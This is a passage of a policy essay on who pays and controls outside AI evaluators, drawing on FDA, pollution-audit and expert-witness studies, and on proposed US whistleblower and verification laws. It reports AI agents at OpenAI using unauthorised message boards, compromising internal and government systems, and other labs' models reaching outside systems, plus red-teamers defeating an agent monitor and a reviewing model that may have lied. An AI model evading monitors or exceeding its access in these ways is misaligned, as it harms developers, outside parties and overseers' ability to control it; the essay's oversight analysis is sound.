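None of this evidence shows that fees or deadlines change reviewers' decisions. Neither the application fee nor the deadline depends on whether the FDA approves the drug. A reviewer who is short of time could protect herself by rejecting it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators may tend to approve drugs instead because politicians and the press judge them by how many they approve, companies and patients immediately protest a refusal, and the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. All of these pressures would also exist at an agency funded entirely by taxes.

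The studies of deadlines cannot show whether relying on industry's money affects reviewers' decisions, because every drug they compare went through an agency that relied on it. If dependence on fees made reviewers slightly too lenient all year, drugs approved near a deadline and drugs approved at other times would both be riskier, and a comparison between them would show no difference.

Fees may still affect safety through the deadlines that companies obtained in exchange for them. Carpenter and colleagues point out that missing these deadlines could have cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars for staff. Even a reviewer with no wish to please anyone could respond to that threat by hurrying every application, including those from companies that had paid nothing. The remedy would be longer or more flexible deadlines. Replacing the fees with public money would not help if Congress kept the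 same deadlines.

It is hard to test directly whether reviewers favour companies that pay fees. Fee-exempt applications face the same deadlines as the others, but they are a poor comparison because they come mostly from small companies or concern rare diseases, for which the FDA already accepts less evidence. One more fee also makes almost no difference to the agency's income, so reviewers have little reason to notice who has paid. If dependence on fees matters, it probably affects how the FDA treats the whole industry, and researchers have no equivalent agency to compare it with. Regulators in Europe and Australia rely even more on fees, but they also differ from the FDA in law, politics and staffing, so a comparison would not isolate the effect of money.

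Researchers also have very little evidence about refusals. Carpenter and colleagues left out drugs that never won approval, partly because the FDA does not release consistent data on them, and Cohen and colleagues could not see when regulators turned drugs down. If deadlines also lead to hasty refusals, some patients lose a drug that would have helped them. The best evidence that reviewers refuse too few drugs would be in the applications they nearly rejected. Some FDA staff said in surveys that they had felt pressure to approve drugs despite their doubts, but their answers do not show whether the pressure came from fees, deadlines, patients or managers' views.

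## Who pays the outside evaluators of AI, and what can they publish?

Economists have tested experimentally how pollution auditors are affected by who pays them, and psychologists have run a similar experiment on expert witnesses. Researchers cannot do the same with the FDA, because they cannot exempt half of all drug companies from its fees. The existing results matter for the third-party evaluators that test AI models, because the developer usually chooses the evaluators and decides what they see, and may soon have to pay them.

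### Two experiments on paid checkers

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants, about half of which stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent teams then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

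Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for soot and dust, when the true share was about 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. The plants then polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and most of the drop came from the dirtiest ones.

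Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly only under the new one, so the reform changed how the same people behaved. It's harder to say which part of the reform did this, because every plant in the new system got all the changes together. Random assignment stopped plants from replacing auditors who gave them bad results. The central fund took control of the fee away from the plant, and the flat rate was enough to pay for real measurements. Repeat visits made false readings risky. A reform that copied only the central fund might achieve much less.

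Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether experts favour the side that hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read the same offenders' files and score them on two standard risk-assessment instruments. They told some that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores than the defence's, by up to 0.85 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%.

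The gap was larger on the instrument that left more to the expert's judgement. According to UVA Health, some experts showed no bias, but most pairs of opposing experts differed by more than chance would explain.

In a real trial, lawyers can pick experts who already lean their way. Random assignment ruled that out in the experiment, and experts received the same fee whichever side they believed had hired them. The remaining explanations for the bias are loyalty to the client, the way the client's lawyer described the case, and the hope of more work. The experiment had no group working for a neutral court, so it doesn't show whether a neutral employer would have removed the bias.

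AI evaluators both take measurements and make judgments. Testing whether a model can break into a computer is fairly close to measuring smoke from a chimney, because someone else can repeat the test. Deciding whether a company's safeguards are adequate is closer to scoring an offender, and the client's wishes can influence that answer more.

### Who pays AI's evaluators today

METR, which investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, is funded mainly by donations. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. Its supporters include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. METR's funding update reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

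Refusing AI companies' money makes it harder for an evaluator to recruit. Barnes, METR's founder, explains that METR has to compete with those companies for the staff it needs.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, also relies mainly on donors. It says its largest recent gift was $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in October 2026. Donors can influence an evaluator too. Many funders of AI testing worry about catastrophes, so an organisation that depends on them has some reason to find alarming results interesting.

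Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, run on public money. Politicians set their budgets, so a developer can't cut them, but those politicians may want their country's AI companies to do well.

An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the company's permission for inside access, and it may not get that permission again if it embarrasses the company.

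### What METR could see and publish

METR's terms have varied between evaluations. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before it was published, a condition that METR said applied to none of its other reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. According to METR's summary, the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the report but had no editorial control.

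Evaluators can still publish criticism under such terms. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. An evaluator that has seen the full text can also tell readers whether the redactions are reasonable. After reviewing a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage, METR judged the redactions justified on balance.

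The Hugging Face inquiry was a harder test because it dealt with an embarrassing failure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions.

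Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The limits on the investigation kept the investigators from examining either activity, or from assessing OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.

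METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents the day before its staff arrived at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the proposal's central questions were what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how those motives arose from training and deployment. The agreed scope covered the agents' reasoning but excluded how their behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI was more generous with data. It had planned a two-day visit and at first gave the investigators about 285 records of what individual agents did and thought. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended up with about 1,300 records. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers' access to that model as well.

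The investigators had only six days on site and a lot of material, so they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of it. Copies of that model made up the other 5% or so of the agents. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied. With more time, the investigators could have checked far more by hand.

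OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report, except the general terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to OpenAI had over 100. In return, METR could state at the top of the public report whether OpenAI had cut anything important without a note in the text, and it wrote that OpenAI had not.

METR also disclosed a pressure that did not come from fees. Its work depends on good relations with companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Murrie's experts may also have wanted to stay on good terms with their supposed clients.

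METR's later work at OpenAI covered some of what the inquiry had left out. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and in October METR reported that they had found several new weaknesses. By then OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, its contact for the earlier inquiry.

Anthropic offered broader terms after some of its own models reached outside systems during tests. Anthropic says that under an agreement announced in September, METR has eight weeks, can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and can talk to employees allowed to share confidential information. In October Anthropic also gave METR staff near-employee access, and METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research that month.

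Anthropic's agreement still has a weakness, because both sides must agree to extend the eight weeks. If METR found something serious in week seven, it would need the company's consent to keep investigating after week eight.

### Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

A bill before the US Congress would require outside review. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026. Like other pending bills, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

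The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every large developer to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill defines this as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would license verifiers and could revoke their licences.

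A verifier would have far stronger rights than METR had at OpenAI. The developer would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and the verifier's report would have to describe any material limits. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back bad news. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

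The developer would publish the report within 30 days. It could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to explain each kind of redaction. Federal or state attorneys general who thought the developer had redacted too much could ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions.

The bill is much weaker on who controls the verifier. The developer picks its verifier from the licensed list and pays it. The bill doesn't set a minimum term, require rotation or restrict dismissal. Its ban on fees that depend on results covers only the annual audit. The Commerce Department would have to write conflict-of-interest rules, which could fill some of these gaps.

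Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from one developer and $100 million in all. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points, which is an expected loss of $6 million in annual fees. A lenient report carries a 2% chance that the Commerce Department later revokes the verifier's licence, which is an expected loss of $2 million. The verifier therefore expects to lose less money by being lenient. If it had a three-year contract that only the department could end early, a harsh report would cost it nothing until the contract came up for renewal.

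The threat of losing a licence is therefore important. Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had not acted on its advice. But this would happen only after someone discovered the failure. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

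Supporters see competition between verifiers as a strength. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that rules written into law can't keep up with the technology, but competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also praises the bill's flexibility. Competition should improve testing if developers want the most rigorous verifier. But Gujarat's plants could also choose among auditors, and those auditors reported readings just under the limit.

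Some in the industry object to the burden instead. One critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* attacked an earlier draft of the bill for its "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data. Virginia is studying a similar idea. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* required a state technology commission to report by November 2026 on using verification organisations and, if it favoured them, on whether the state could license them.

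### Approval on the FDA's model

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an AI regulator modelled on the FDA. It would scrutinise only the largest AI projects, starting before training and continuing after release. Developers would need its permission to proceed, so they would have to convince it that their models were safe.

Under such a system, the agency would assign its own staff as reviewers, and the developer could complain about them but not replace them. The developer would still produce much of the evidence, just as drug companies run their own trials. Senior officials could also overrule the reviewers, as Janet Woodcock did over eteplirsen.

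| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who can end the reviewer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat's reformed system | A random draw | A central fund | Not the plant |
| METR's current work | The developer, by inviting it | Donors, with free model use from the developer | The developer, by ending access |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer, or the Commerce Department by revoking the licence |
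| FDA-style approval | The agency | Fees, taxes or both | The agency |

The FDA spreads its fees over thousands of products, so no single company matters much to its budget. An AI regulator funded by fees might have five large payers. If each supplied a fifth of the agency's budget, the agency would lose that money when a company moved abroad or stopped building frontier models, and all five would know this when they negotiated with it.

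### How to charge developers without giving them control

There is still a good case for making developers pay. They create the risk and profit from the models, while taxpayers who may never use AI have less reason to pay for checking it. Public and charitable budgets are small next to the industry's. A developer just above the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would spend an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI. A $50 million annual review would add 1.5% to that, even though it would cost many times what METR's inquiry used in credits.

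The bill itself would charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of a register of large developers. The Commerce Department would need other funding to supervise the verifiers.

A pooled fund would separate paying verifiers from choosing them. Congress could charge every large developer a levy based on its AI spending and have the Commerce Department pay the verifiers from the proceeds. No developer could then use the fee to reward or punish its own verifier. Because so few companies would pay in, the fund would also need a reserve, and the law would have to set the levy so that companies could not bargain over it each year.

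Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but it requires several qualified organisations. Few have both staff who understand frontier models and security good enough to protect a developer's secrets. If only two verifiers qualified, a random draw would still keep the developer from choosing, but each verifier would expect to assess the same companies repeatedly. A regulator could start by drawing from a short list and excluding any verifier with a conflict of interest.

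Fixed terms would protect a verifier that delivers bad news early in its contract. They would also give it time to learn how a developer works, which METR's staff could hardly do in six days. A very long term could make the verifier too friendly with the people it checks, so a sensible rule might be a three-year term with no immediate renewal, and dismissal only by the regulator for a stated reason.

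The repeat measurements from Gujarat are the easiest safeguard to overlook. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but would not require one. Even a modest programme of random checks could often catch misreporting. If a verifier misreports 5 of 50 test results and a second team repeats 10 of the 50 tests, chosen at random, the second team has about a 69% chance of retesting at least one of the misreported results.

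That works only for tests whose results a second team can reproduce. Two honest verifiers may disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a disagreement would not show that either had favoured the developer. For those judgements, a regulator could have a second verifier write its own opinion before seeing the first, then publish both.

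## Which reforms would protect staff better, and what would they cost?

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill before the U.S. Senate, would fill several gaps in the laws that protect AI staff. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide, whether or not safety is part of their job.

### What the bill would protect

A worker could report any of these under the bill:

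- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain state-of-the-art AI;
- a breach of federal law related to AI, or committed while developing, deploying or using it;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security.

She would only need to reasonably believe that she had found one of these. She could tell the US Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers.

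This bill would protect the engineer with the weak sandbox better than SB 53 would, because it sets no minimum number of deaths. But when she finds the weakness, nobody has had a chance to respond to it, so her first report might describe a danger but no failure to respond appropriately. A court that reads the bill strictly could leave that report unprotected. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that staff would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, and that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. The reasonable-belief standard makes that burden lighter than they suggest, but a first report could still go unprotected.

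An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the Department had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal jury. The contributing-factor test would apply. She could win her job back and receive twice her lost pay with interest, plus damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require her to go to arbitration first.

The bill gives an employee up to six years to sue, but she must first complain to the Department, and the bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation safety law that allows only 90 days to do so. An employee who relied on the six years might therefore lose her claim after three months. Congress could prevent this by writing a longer complaint deadline into the bill.

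In the disputes at OpenAI, the bill would probably have covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board about foreign spies. The bill would not have covered the planning document he gave to outside researchers, though OpenAI would have had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him for that alone. Mikita Balesni's internal warnings about less readable models might have been covered if he reasonably believed there was a specific danger, but his and Tomek Korbak's conversations with Ryan Greenblatt would not have been.

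### Why Congress has not passed it

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House version, according to Senator Coons's office (2025). The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to Grassley's office (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

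In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which does not identify an objector or give a reason. A failed request is weak evidence of how many senators support a bill. For example, CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reports that one senator stopped a measure on data centres' energy costs the day after the House passed it by 417 votes to 3.

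Rand Paul did explain why he blocked another AI bill that month, John Kennedy's proposal for a compulsory "kill switch" in advanced AI. He warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). A Republican objection also stopped a safety bill from Mark Warner (Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026)). Paul's complaint about breadth partly applies to Grassley's bill too, because its definition of AI covers most software that learns from data. But a hospital that uses such software would not have to build anything, only avoid punishing staff who report a danger.

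The annual defence bill often includes measures that cannot get their own vote. The House passed its version on 22 July, but the Senate had not begun debating the bill after a procedural vote failed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department among the bill's technology provisions, but no protection for staff at AI companies.

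*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan included whistleblower protections in a draft AI law in June. They later split the draft into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the combined package would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois for three years, or longer if Congress renewed it. If Congress displaced those laws without passing new protections for staff, the engineer could lose her rights under SB 53, but she would keep those under California's general whistleblower law.

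Little time remains before the bill lapses in early January 2027. Kennedy thought an AI bill would be impossible before the midterm elections and probably in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). From January, Democrats will hold at least 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They would still need the president's signature and some Republican votes to end a filibuster, so the bill's Republican sponsors will continue to matter.

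### Would staff win their cases?

The bill's complaint procedure closely follows that of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied more than 700 decisions from that act's first three years. In a 2007 article, he reported that only 3.6% of whistleblowers won at the initial stage and 6.5% won on appeal. He concluded that officials had read the law too narrowly and sometimes misapplied it.

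Employers may settle the strongest claims before anyone rules on them, so low win rates do not prove that most employees who lost had suffered retaliation. But some claims clearly failed because of narrow definitions. Gitau and colleagues cite Grassley and another senator, who complained that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended coverage to employees of subsidiaries in 2010.

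When employees have little chance of winning, better rules of proof help them more than larger awards. If a claim is worth $1 million and the employee has a 3.6% chance of winning, her expected award is $36,000. Doubling the award would add $36,000, while raising her chance of winning to 20% would add $164,000.

Gitau and colleagues propose copying California's 90-day presumption of retaliation. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite the executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to "adult mode", and argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. A presumption would have helped her, provided her objection counted as a protected disclosure.

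The presumption would create two problems in safety teams. A researcher who reports a new danger every month is always within 90 days of a report, so the company would start every disciplinary case against her at a disadvantage. An employee who expects a bad review could also file a report beforehand to gain its protection. Congress could reduce both problems by applying the presumption only to reports made outside the ordinary release process, such as a complaint to the board or a regulator.

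### Outside testers and silencing agreements

The bill would leave out METR's staff and many other outside evaluators, because the developers they test do not pay them. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who gets access to a company's non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite a 2013 law that protects federal contractors' employees who report wrongdoing, even though the government doesn't employ them.

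Protecting outside testers who report problems could backfire while testing is voluntary, because a company that fears their reports can invite fewer testers or show them less. It could not do that if the law required the tests, so Congress would do best to protect outside testers in the same law that makes developers admit them. California is already moving towards a formal market for such testing. In September it enacted a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

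The bill's ban on waivers would stop a company from using a contract to defeat a whistleblower's claim, but it sets no penalty for asking staff to sign a contract that wrongly appears to forbid reports. Staff who believe the contract won't report, so they will have no claim for the ban to protect. Gitau and colleagues propose making it unlawful to impose or threaten to enforce such terms, as the SEC's rule already does for reports about securities.

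This is one of the cheapest reforms. A company could comply by adding a clear sentence to its agreements saying that staff may report dangers to the listed authorities. It could still forbid staff to give secrets to rivals or the press.

### Equity, fines and other additions

It is unclear whether back pay includes shares. Suppose an Anthropic engineer earns the $557,000 a year that Ganz and Koch cite as the median, half of it in equity, and is out of work for a year. Double back pay would be $557,000 if courts count only salary, which equals what she lost, and $1,114,000 if they also count equity. Gitau and colleagues would name equity in the bill because court decisions on unvested shares are few and inconsistent.

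That change would compensate someone after a company had punished her. It would not have prevented OpenAI's old exit agreements, which threatened people who had made no report. A law could address such agreements directly by expressly banning companies from cancelling people's vested equity because they refuse to promise silence. Companies could still recover shares from someone who had stolen secrets or obtained the shares by fraud. The ban would cost an honest employer almost nothing.

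Gitau and colleagues also propose fines for retaliation of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $200 million, enough to matter even to a very rich developer. That maximum would suit a deliberate campaign against a whistleblower better than one manager's misjudgement, so the law would need to specify how officials should set the amount.

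Their other additions would bring different costs.

| Proposed addition | What it would do for staff | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cover breaches of state AI laws | Give federal protection to someone reporting a breach of SB 53 | Federal officials would have to interpret state law |
| Protect refusal of unlawful orders | Let staff decline a task they reasonably believe is illegal | Work could stop before anyone has checked whether they are right |
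| Allow court orders during a case | Keep someone in her job until a decision | The company might have to keep a person it suspects of leaking |
| Protect immigration status | Let a foreign worker stay and work for up to two years, renewable during the case | Officials would have to screen out claims filed only to stay |
| Make deliberate retaliation a crime | Put managers, as well as the company's money, at risk | Managers might avoid justified dismissals |

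The criminal penalty goes too far as drafted. The maximum would be one year in prison, but five if the employee had reported a substantial danger to health, safety or national security. Most reports by AI safety staff would be about such a danger, so the five-year maximum would usually apply.

### Would rewards bring more reports?

The bill offers whistleblowers no payment for information. Beri and Baker recommend one modelled on the SEC's, which is 10% to 30% of the sanctions that result from a tip.

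Their 30 cases give only indirect support for this. They filled in 58 fields for each case from interviews and news reports, which usually took one and a half to three hours. They gave ranges where facts were missing and compared several people's accounts to avoid relying on whistleblowers' flattering descriptions of themselves. At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive and at least 33% a grudge, often together with other motives. Money played a part in 27% of cases.

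Money may still matter a lot, despite these figures. Only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them, and the sample leaves out people who stayed silent because they could not afford to lose their jobs. The obstacles the 30 overcame may be more informative. At least 43% feared retaliation, at least 47% faced social pressure, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report.

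Better evidence comes from a 2010 paper, "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?", in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain all of this large gap.

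A reward set as a percentage of the sanction can pay whistleblowers in fraud cases, but it would pay an engineer nothing for reporting a dangerous test that was legal. Even the maximum penalty of $1 million for a breach of SB 53 would yield a reward of only $100,000 to $300,000 at the SEC's rates of 10% to 30%. The top of that range is about half a year's median pay for an Anthropic engineer. Replacing three years of that pay would require a sanction of nearly $5.6 million, even at the 30% rate.

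Rewards based on a share of the fine could also tempt someone to delay reporting a violation until it grows and the likely fine increases. A report of an unsafe test is most valuable before any harm occurs. A fixed payment for information that leads a regulator to stop a serious danger would therefore suit AI better, although officials would find it harder to decide who had earned it.

One worry is that rewards attract false tips. Beri and Baker argue that false tips harm compliance only if they succeed, because a company that expects to be punished even if it obeys the law has no reason to obey it. That is right about deterrence, but companies and officials still spend time on tips that fail. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, when 47 people received awards. Beri and Baker estimate that 30 to 50 staff sift these tips. If there are 40, each handles about 625 a year,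 or two or three every working day.

### The employers' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to resist wider rights to disclose, because dismissing someone who leaks a secret doesn't make it secret again. The design of a leading model may have cost billions of dollars to develop, and a rival that learns the main idea can save months of work. A description of a weakness in a sandbox could show people how to attack it.

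Government recipients can also leak reports or be hacked. In September 2026 companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems, and Lau and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents had reached US and Australian government websites. An agency inbox holding reports of unfixed weaknesses at every major developer would be an attractive target. Grassley's bill would let staff send such reports to any member of Congress or law enforcement agency, and many of these have no secure way to store them.

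Some reports will also be wrong. A specialist may see one weak safeguard and not know about three others that another team built. If officials halt a project whenever they receive a report, mistaken reports could delay useful products and security fixes.

The objection safety researchers should take most seriously is that stronger protections for whistleblowers could reduce trust among colleagues. Teams find problems by sharing half-formed doubts, and a manager who writes "this could go badly wrong" in a chat may be doing her job well. If she expects a colleague to send the message to Congress as proof of recklessness, she may stop writing such things down. Both the company and any later investigator would then have a poorer record of the company's risks.

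### Limits that would meet some of these concerns

These arguments support limits on where detailed technical information goes, but none of them justifies punishing a confidential report to a competent authority. Congress could name one office with secure systems and cleared staff to receive model designs and details of unfixed security flaws. Safety staff could still tell any member of Congress that a danger existed and that the office held the details.

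The law could also protect only the technical detail reasonably needed to explain the danger. The engineer can show that her sandbox is weak without handing over the model's architecture. Courts should forgive reasonable mistakes, because she may not know what an investigator will need. In return, Congress could extend the immunity for revealing trade secrets to cover reports to the secure office about dangers that break no law. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts and leaves that immunity unchanged, so an employer could argue that she lost her protection by including a trade secret.

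A reasonable-belief standard excludes knowing falsehoods and wild guesses but still covers honest mistakes. It should cover them, because a person who has to be right before speaking will often wait too long. A better way to protect against mistakes is for the recipient to check the report, hear from the company and act only on claims the evidence supports.

Public disclosure is harder to limit in this way. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if earlier reports had failed, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believed that other channels were futile or would lead to retaliation. They exclude classified information but not details that would help an attacker. Security researchers often warn the public that a flaw exists but withhold the instructions for exploiting it until someone fixes it. A similar rule could let the engineer say that a company was about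 to run an unsafe test without saying how to break the sandbox.

Fear of punishment also damages trust, because staff who expect it keep their doubts to themselves. A company that answers internal reports quickly gives employees less reason to take their concerns outside. It could also protect candid discussion by promising not to discipline anyone for doubts expressed in good faith.

### Who would act on the report?

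Even perfect protection from retaliation would not stop the engineer's test. Grassley's bill does not require anyone to investigate the danger she reports. The Labor Department would decide, perhaps months later, whether her employer had punished her unlawfully, but it would not assess the sandbox. A member of Congress could ask questions and hold a hearing, but could not order the company to delay the test.

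The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has relevant expertise but no general power to halt a test. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a spending package Congress was completing in early 2026 allowed the center up to $10 million. An office of 40 specialists costing $300,000 each, including overheads, would need $12 million a year for staff alone. It would also have to compete for recruits with AI companies, which pay far more.

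Developers' voluntary promises do not fill this gap. On 29 September 2026, leading companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Grassley's bill does not clearly cover disclosures to the auditors or the committee, so an employee who took evidence to either might have no protection.

If 30% of staff who find a serious danger report it, and the recipient understands and can act in time on 5% of those reports, then 1.5% of the dangers lead to action. Stronger rights that doubled reporting to 60% would raise that to 3%. An office that could act on half the reports would raise it to 15% even if reporting stayed at 30%, and its success would probably encourage others who now doubt that anyone would listen.

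A dedicated office could help staff before they file a formal report. Beri and Baker suggest that it advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to believe there is a violation. If the law also treated reliance on that advice as reasonable, an employee would know whether she met that standard before risking her job. The office would need to keep its advisers separate from its investigators, so that asking a question did not automatically start a case against her employer.

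To stop the test, the office would also need authority to demand records, inspect the sandbox and order a short delay, subject to a quick appeal by the company. Congress could let a credible report from an employee trigger an urgent inspection by the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would let the department's secretary suspend models. A correct report could then reach someone able to stop the test before it began, though the developer might lose a few days if the report was mistaken.
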